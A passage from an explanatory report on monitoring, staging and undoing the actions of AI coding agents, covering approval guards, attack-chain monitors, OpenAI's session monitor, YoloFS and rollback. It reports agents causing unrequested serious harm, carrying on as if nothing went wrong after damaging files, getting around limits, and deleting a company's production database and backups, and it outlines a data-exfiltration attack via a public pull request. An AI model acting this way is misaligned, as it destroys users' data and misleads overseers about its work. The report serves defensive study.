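The guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. Both totals are high, and only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had originally succeeded would have finished without a prompt under the guard. The researchers left the list of trusted destinations empty, so an operator could probably reduce the number of prompts by filling it in. All the runs came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a replay can't show what the agent or the user would have done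 after a prompt.

ChainWatch, a more elaborate design, looks for patterns in an agent's last ten calls. A statistical model assigns each call to one of six stages of an attack, from exploring the available tools to sending data out. One rule blocks a network call if it carries data the agent read in the previous five calls. Narayan and colleagues traced an attack like the one Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub and found that the rule would have blocked the public pull request. But they assigned the values for each step by hand and have not built the system. A fixed window can also miss a chain that unfolds slowly, whereas the maintainer's monitor covers the whole session.

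OpenAI uses a monitor of this kind on an internal model that can work for days at a time. The monitor reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a limit. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts. It has since adjusted the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

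None of these sources measures how long detection takes or how often a working monitor raises a false alarm. Narayan and colleagues say that no existing benchmark can test their design, because none has labelled sessions in which harmless-looking calls build towards an attack. An operator can't yet use published figures to choose a monitor, and would have to measure detection time and the false alarm rate on its own agents.

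### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Records of past sessions can also help a company compare approval modes. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. It included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. For each session, a model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action.

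Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. "Serious" here means at least 7 on Anthropic's ten-point scale, where 7 is the level of deleting rows from a production database. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode causes serious harm in ordinary use. Suppose the pipeline flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions. The reported percentages would then mean about 6 harmful sessions in manual mode and 7 in auto mode, so auto mode would have more harmful sessions despite its lower percentage. This would be true whenever auto mode triggered flags more than 2.6 times as often as manual mode. Anthropic doesn't publish how often it flagged sessions or how many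 it graded.

Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because they worked on production systems, where mistakes are more serious. The grading model could also have made errors, particularly in judging what a user had authorised. The result is consistent with Anthropic's trial of 1,053 testers but is weaker evidence that auto mode itself reduces harm.

### Holding file changes until the user accepts them

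An operator can repair damage more easily if the agent's changes are not final. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents a design for this, based on 290 reports of file misuse. The researchers collected the reports from February 2024 to March 2026, mostly from GitHub issues and also from social media, product forums, blogs and a national vulnerability database. They removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

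Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated impact. Where the reports of harm and attacks gave enough detail, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did (rounded). The real share of unnoticed harm is probably higher, because people rarely report a loss they don't know about. The damage was at least partly unrecoverable in 40% of cases. In 68%, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, so its own account of its work is a poor substitute for a log.

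The researchers built YoloFS, a filesystem that sits between the agent and the user's real files:

1. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had happened.
2. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and shows the agent which files changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
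3. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or rejects them. The agent can't accept its own changes.

In a test of YoloFS, Claude Code ran 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the remaining 3, it accepted the changes as normal, for instance when a deployment script deleted the source code after copying it. YoloFS still held those changes for the user to reject, but the test didn't measure whether real users would spot them. The projects also had at most 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to see.

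On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of times a user had to respond before the agent could continue from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. This count excludes the final review, which could take much longer after a day's work than after a single file operation.

Once an agent has read a password, YoloFS can't undo that, so it prompts the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places. It also doesn't cover changes outside the filesystem, such as a sent email, a payment or a deleted row in an online database.

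### Undoing changes in outside services

For some outside actions, the operator can prepare a second action that compensates for the first, such as a refund for a payment. *POLAR* (2026) describes SagaLLM, a system that prepares these compensating actions in advance and runs them in reverse order if a job fails. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes sorting actions beforehand by whether the operator can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for the last group, which includes sending an email. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents offered any way to roll back a change.

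Undoing an agent's change can erase work that someone else has since done on the same material. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, simulated a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph, and then restored the original file, which erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. Merging the changes removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits affected the same line, a person had to resolve the conflict. Deleting a database table that the agent had created returned the database to its original state, but also destroyed a row that someone had added later. An operator should therefore check what has changed since the mistake before reversing it.

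### Revocation, rate limits and backups

If an agent may be under an attacker's influence, the operator should first cut off its access. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If each agent has its own identity, the operator can revoke its token without locking out an employee. The operator should then confirm that the old token no longer works, which Cline failed to do. The operator should also clear any remembered "allow" decisions because, according to the guidance, an attacker could exploit them.

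A rate limit restricts how much damage an agent can do before anyone notices. If a maintainer takes 30 minutes to react, an agent that closes 4,000 issues an hour will have closed about 2,000. With a cap of 20 an hour, it will have closed at most 20, which the maintainer can reopen by hand.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and all volume-level backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent did this with one request to the cloud provider, Railway, so a cap would not have helped. The outage lasted 30 hours. According to the company's founder, Railway kept those backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so deleting the volume destroyed both. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*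 reports that Railway later restored the lost data from off-site backups.
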